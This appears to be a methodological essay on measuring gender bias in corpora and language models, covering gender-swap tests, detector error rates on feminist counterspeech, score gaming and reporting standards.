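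Suppose two newspapers have only sport and arts sections, and in both newspapers women are 20% of the people mentioned in sport and 50% of those mentioned in the arts. Sport accounts for 80% of the mentions in the first newspaper and 20% in the second. Women's overall share is then 26% in the first and 44% in the second, although their share within each section is the same in both.

If a difference disappears when the researcher compares texts within the same section, the measure was mostly picking up differences in topic. The overall figure is still useful, because giving a lot of space to men's sport is an editorial choice that a feminist critic might object to. The researcher should report both the overall figure and the figures for each section.

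The same approach works for other rival explanations. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (X, 2026) tested whether language models link certain Chilean surnames with high social status. Elite surnames are often rare, so the models might have been reacting to rarity. X therefore added a group of rare surnames with no particular status. All eight models still associated the elite surnames with higher status, so rarity alone could not explain the result. Research on gender needs similar controls because word frequency can distort embedding scores.

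### Swapping the genders

Another test is to swap the women and men in a text and run the measure again. Suppose a program labels men as agents 30 percentage points more often than women in a novel. If the program treats both genders alike, it should label women as agents 30 points more often than men in the swapped version.

Suppose instead that the women's lead in the swapped version is only 10 points. If *b* is the difference in the writing and *e* is the program's own error, then the original gives *b* + *e* = 30 and the swapped version gives −*b* + *e* = −10. So *b* = 20 and *e* = 10, which means a third of the original gap came from the program. It may, for instance, have lost track of women more often than men. This assumes that the program makes the same error on both versions.

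Swapping the gendered words in a sentence can test a detector of sexist sentences, but the expected result depends on how sexism is defined. The detector should flag both "Women are too emotional to govern" and "Men are too emotional to govern" if the definition covers sexism against anyone, but only the first if it covers only sexism against women. Under either definition, "She chaired the meeting" and "He chaired the meeting" should get the same score.

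Swapping the genders in a whole novel is difficult. *Matriarchy Classics* (Draelos, 2026) describes six years of work on a program that has produced gender-swapped editions of *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. The program uses more than 930 word mappings and a separate list of new names for each novel, such as David for Daisy and Theodore for Elizabeth. It changes each word at most once, so that "man" doesn't become "woman" and then "man" again.

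The method breaks down in several ways:

- "Her" can become "him" or "his". The program asks a language model to choose the pronoun, and then inserts it by rule. In one sentence the model chose badly, and David "put his arm through her abruptly".
- "Count" can be a title or a verb, and "miss" has the same problem. The program swaps these words only when they have a capital letter. This protects "I count the apples", but a sentence that begins "Count the apples" would still go wrong.
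- Some words have no real counterpart. "Nymph" becomes "satyr", and pregnancy stays as it is, so David has a baby.
- Some words are gendered only in context. A man in *Gatsby* has shaving lather on his cheekbone, so Draelos moved the lather to a woman's ankle by hand, while acknowledging that few women shaved their legs at the time.

The program also exchanges "beautiful" and "handsome". That makes the novel read naturally, but it would spoil a test of which adjectives writers use for women, because it changes the words the researcher wants to study. A swap used to test a measure should leave those words unchanged.

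Draelos estimates that 1% of the sentences in *Gatsby* needed correction, but that figure comes from dividing 42 corrected sentences by 4,152 gendered words. Dividing by the novel's 3,407 sentences gives 1.2%. The estimate for *Pride and Prejudice* is 0.2%, but Draelos checked only excerpts of that book, so some errors probably remain.

Asking a chatbot to do the whole gender swap is riskier. In July 2026 Draelos gave ChatGPT a passage in which the narrator of *Gatsby* has a dog and "a Finnish woman" who cooks his breakfast. ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but not the woman's. Draelos thinks this happened because the swap would have had a man cooking breakfast, though one sentence can't establish the cause. If chatbots tend to leave stereotypes unswapped, the test would fail on the passages where it matters most.

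### Running the measure on feminist criticism

A measure of sexist language should give low scores to criticism of sexism. Researchers can test this by collecting articles and comments that criticise sexism, preferably from the corpus under study, and counting how many the detector flags. People should first read the texts to check for sexism, since a critic of one kind of sexism can express another.

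*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach to hate speech, pairing hateful statements with replies that repeated some of the same words. One statement called feminism "a divisive force in society", and the reply used almost the same phrase to dispute that claim.

| Detector | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
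|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4% | 61% |

The insult score from Perspective, a widely used comment moderation tool, wrongly flagged the fewest replies, but only because it flagged few texts of any kind. Researchers therefore need to report both how often a tool flags texts wrongly and how often it misses texts it should flag. GPT-4 was over three times as likely to flag a reply wrongly if it had also failed to recognise that the reply was mentioning the words rather than using them. Explaining this distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. These models are now old, but Bazaid and Zubiaga found that the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra also labelled some replies to sexism as sexist.

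Such errors can make comparisons between corpora misleading. Suppose a second corpus also has 100,000 sentences, 1% of them sexist, but contains much more discussion of sexism. The detector still finds 90% of the sexist sentences, but now wrongly flags 10% of the non-sexist ones.

| | First corpus | Second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sexist sentences flagged | 900 | 900 |
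| Other sentences flagged | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Total flagged | 5,850 | 10,800 |

The second corpus looks almost twice as sexist, although the two contain the same number of sexist sentences. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

The corrected share of sexist sentences is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01 in the first corpus and (0.108 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.01 in the second. But when sexist sentences are rare, a small error in the false-flag rate changes the result a lot. If the researcher estimated that rate in the first corpus at 4.5% instead of 5%, the corrected share would be 1.6%, and at 5.5% it would be 0.4%. To estimate the rate to within half a percentage point, the researcher would need about 7,300 sentences that are not sexist.

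Reading the flagged sentences is much more efficient. From a random sample of 500 flagged sentences per corpus, the researcher could estimate that the detector had found 900 sexist sentences in each corpus, give or take about 190 in the first and 260 in the second, so the apparent doubling would disappear. This count leaves out the sexist sentences the detector missed, so the comparison is fair only if it misses about the same share in both corpora.

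### When people try to improve the score

Jacobs and Wallach point out that when school districts judged teachers by scores based on their students' tests, teachers began to teach to the test. An editor could similarly lower a sexism score by publishing fewer articles about harassment. Wallach and colleagues also warn that if an AI company suppressed demeaning text, it might block useful answers to people who want help writing about their own experiences.

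An early experiment with AI shows how easily a bias score can improve without clear evidence that anything else has. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (Borchers, Gala and colleagues, 2022) measured bias in advertisements that GPT-3 wrote for 15 jobs. Its score counted words linked to male bias, such as stereotypically masculine words and superlatives. Prompts that asked for unbiased or diverse hiring lowered the score by only 1.3%. Training GPT-3 further on 127 real advertisements, the lowest-scoring 10% for each job, lowered it by 41.8%.

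Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same score to choose the training advertisements and to judge the results. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 learned to use fewer of the words the score counted. The score also left out the list of stereotypically feminine words, so an advertisement full of them could have looked unbiased. The team didn't test whether the new wording changed who applied.

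In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) judged their results with several existing measures. They compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms, such as "policeman" and "police officer", and put the neutral terms into a small training corpus. In half the runs, they also replaced "he" and "she" with "they". They trained three small language models on this text, producing 12 versions.

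CrowS-Pairs measures the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model favours the stereotype, so the ideal score is 50%. All 12 trained versions of the models moved closer to 50%. RedditBias also compares stereotyped sentences with altered ones, but 10 of the 12 versions got worse on its gender scale. Six of the trained versions showed statistically significant gender bias on this scale, though none of the original models had.

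Bartl and Leavy report an overall reduction in stereotyping, partly because they highlight the best versions of two of the models. They also warn that better scores don't guarantee a model free of bias. One version scored an almost ideal 49% on CrowS-Pairs, but this average hid opposite leanings, with 55% on sentences that express stereotypes and 40% on sentences that contradict them.

Changing a model to improve its bias score can also damage something that the score doesn't measure. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) switched off the 50 neurons (individual units of a network) that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in Llama 3.1 8B. The average probability of a stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%. But the probability of a correct answer when a word does specify gender, as in "The woman is nice, isn't she", also fell, from 91% to 80%. A test made up only of stereotypes would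 not have detected this second drop.

### Whether better scores bring better treatment

Borchers and colleagues left open whether less biased wording changes what happens to real applicants. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) describes a test of rewritten job advertisements on data from a hiring platform. A fairness ratio for women rose from 0.618 to 0.668 (*p* = 0.069). This is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers tested ten measures and counted any *p*-value below 0.10 as significant, so chance alone could easily produce one such result. The overall diversity score didn't improve.

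X tested the link directly by measuring how strongly each of eight models associated surnames with status and comparing that with how the model scored otherwise identical applicants. The correlation was 0.20, but with only eight models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The models' decisions also barely favored elite surnames, which left little for the associations to predict. The study is good evidence that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its structured decisions. It is weaker evidence that associations and decisions are unrelated in general, and it concerns class, not gender.

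X treated a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations as too small to matter. That threshold may be too high when few people are chosen. If scores follow a normal curve and 1% of one group reaches the shortlist, 1.3% of a group whose average is 0.1 standard deviations higher would reach it, giving its members a 30% better chance. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), another study of AI hiring, several models had small average gaps between groups but were still far from the fair outcome on shortlists.

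Studies may disagree partly because they use one measure for associations and another for behaviour. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used a single measure for both and found that Llama 3 8B's gender leanings on occupations kept the same direction after prompting. A low association score may therefore be a reasonable sign of progress, but finding out whether an employer treats women fairly requires examining its decisions.

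### What to report

Wallach and colleagues say that a measurement should always come with clear descriptions of the definition, the tool and the tests of validity, and that the standard of evidence should be higher when more is at stake. For a measure of gender bias in a corpus, a useful report would include:

- the definition, the unit counted, the comparison group, the baseline, and the result that would have contradicted the claim, all fixed before counting;
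- the size, dates, sources and genres of the corpus, and roughly how much of it discusses sexism;
- the word lists, codebook, prompts and exact model versions;
- how many flagged and unflagged passages people read in each corpus, who those people were, how often they agreed, and the error rates with their margins;
- the results for each topic and genre, for the gender-swapped text and for feminist criticism, including any tests that the measure failed;
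- how many cases got no score, and why;
- whether anyone used the same score to choose training data or adjust a model.

Cases without a score can change a comparison considerably. In Guey and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 always refused to choose between job candidates based on their names, so it dropped out of the ranking. Counting the refusals as unbiased answers would have rewarded the model for not answering, and Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately.
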